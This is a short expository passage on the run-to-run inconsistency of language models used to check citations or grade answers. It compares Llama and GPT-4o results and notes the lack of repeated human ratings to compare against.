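Inconsistent verdicts are a bigger problem for a list of flagged citations than for an overall error rate. Many of Llama's individual verdicts changed between runs, but its accuracy varied by only about two percentage points because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Anyone using it to decide which citations to correct could get a very different list each time. Because of this inconsistency, Goo and colleagues saved GPT-4o's individual verdicts with their code so that others can check the ones behind the published results.

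It is unclear whether people grade more consistently than language models. Bologna and colleagues had physicians regrade six answers at the end of their study, too few to support a conclusion. Haldar and Hockenmaier found no repeated human ratings in the benchmarks they used, so they could not compare the models' consistency with that of the people whose labels served as the standard.
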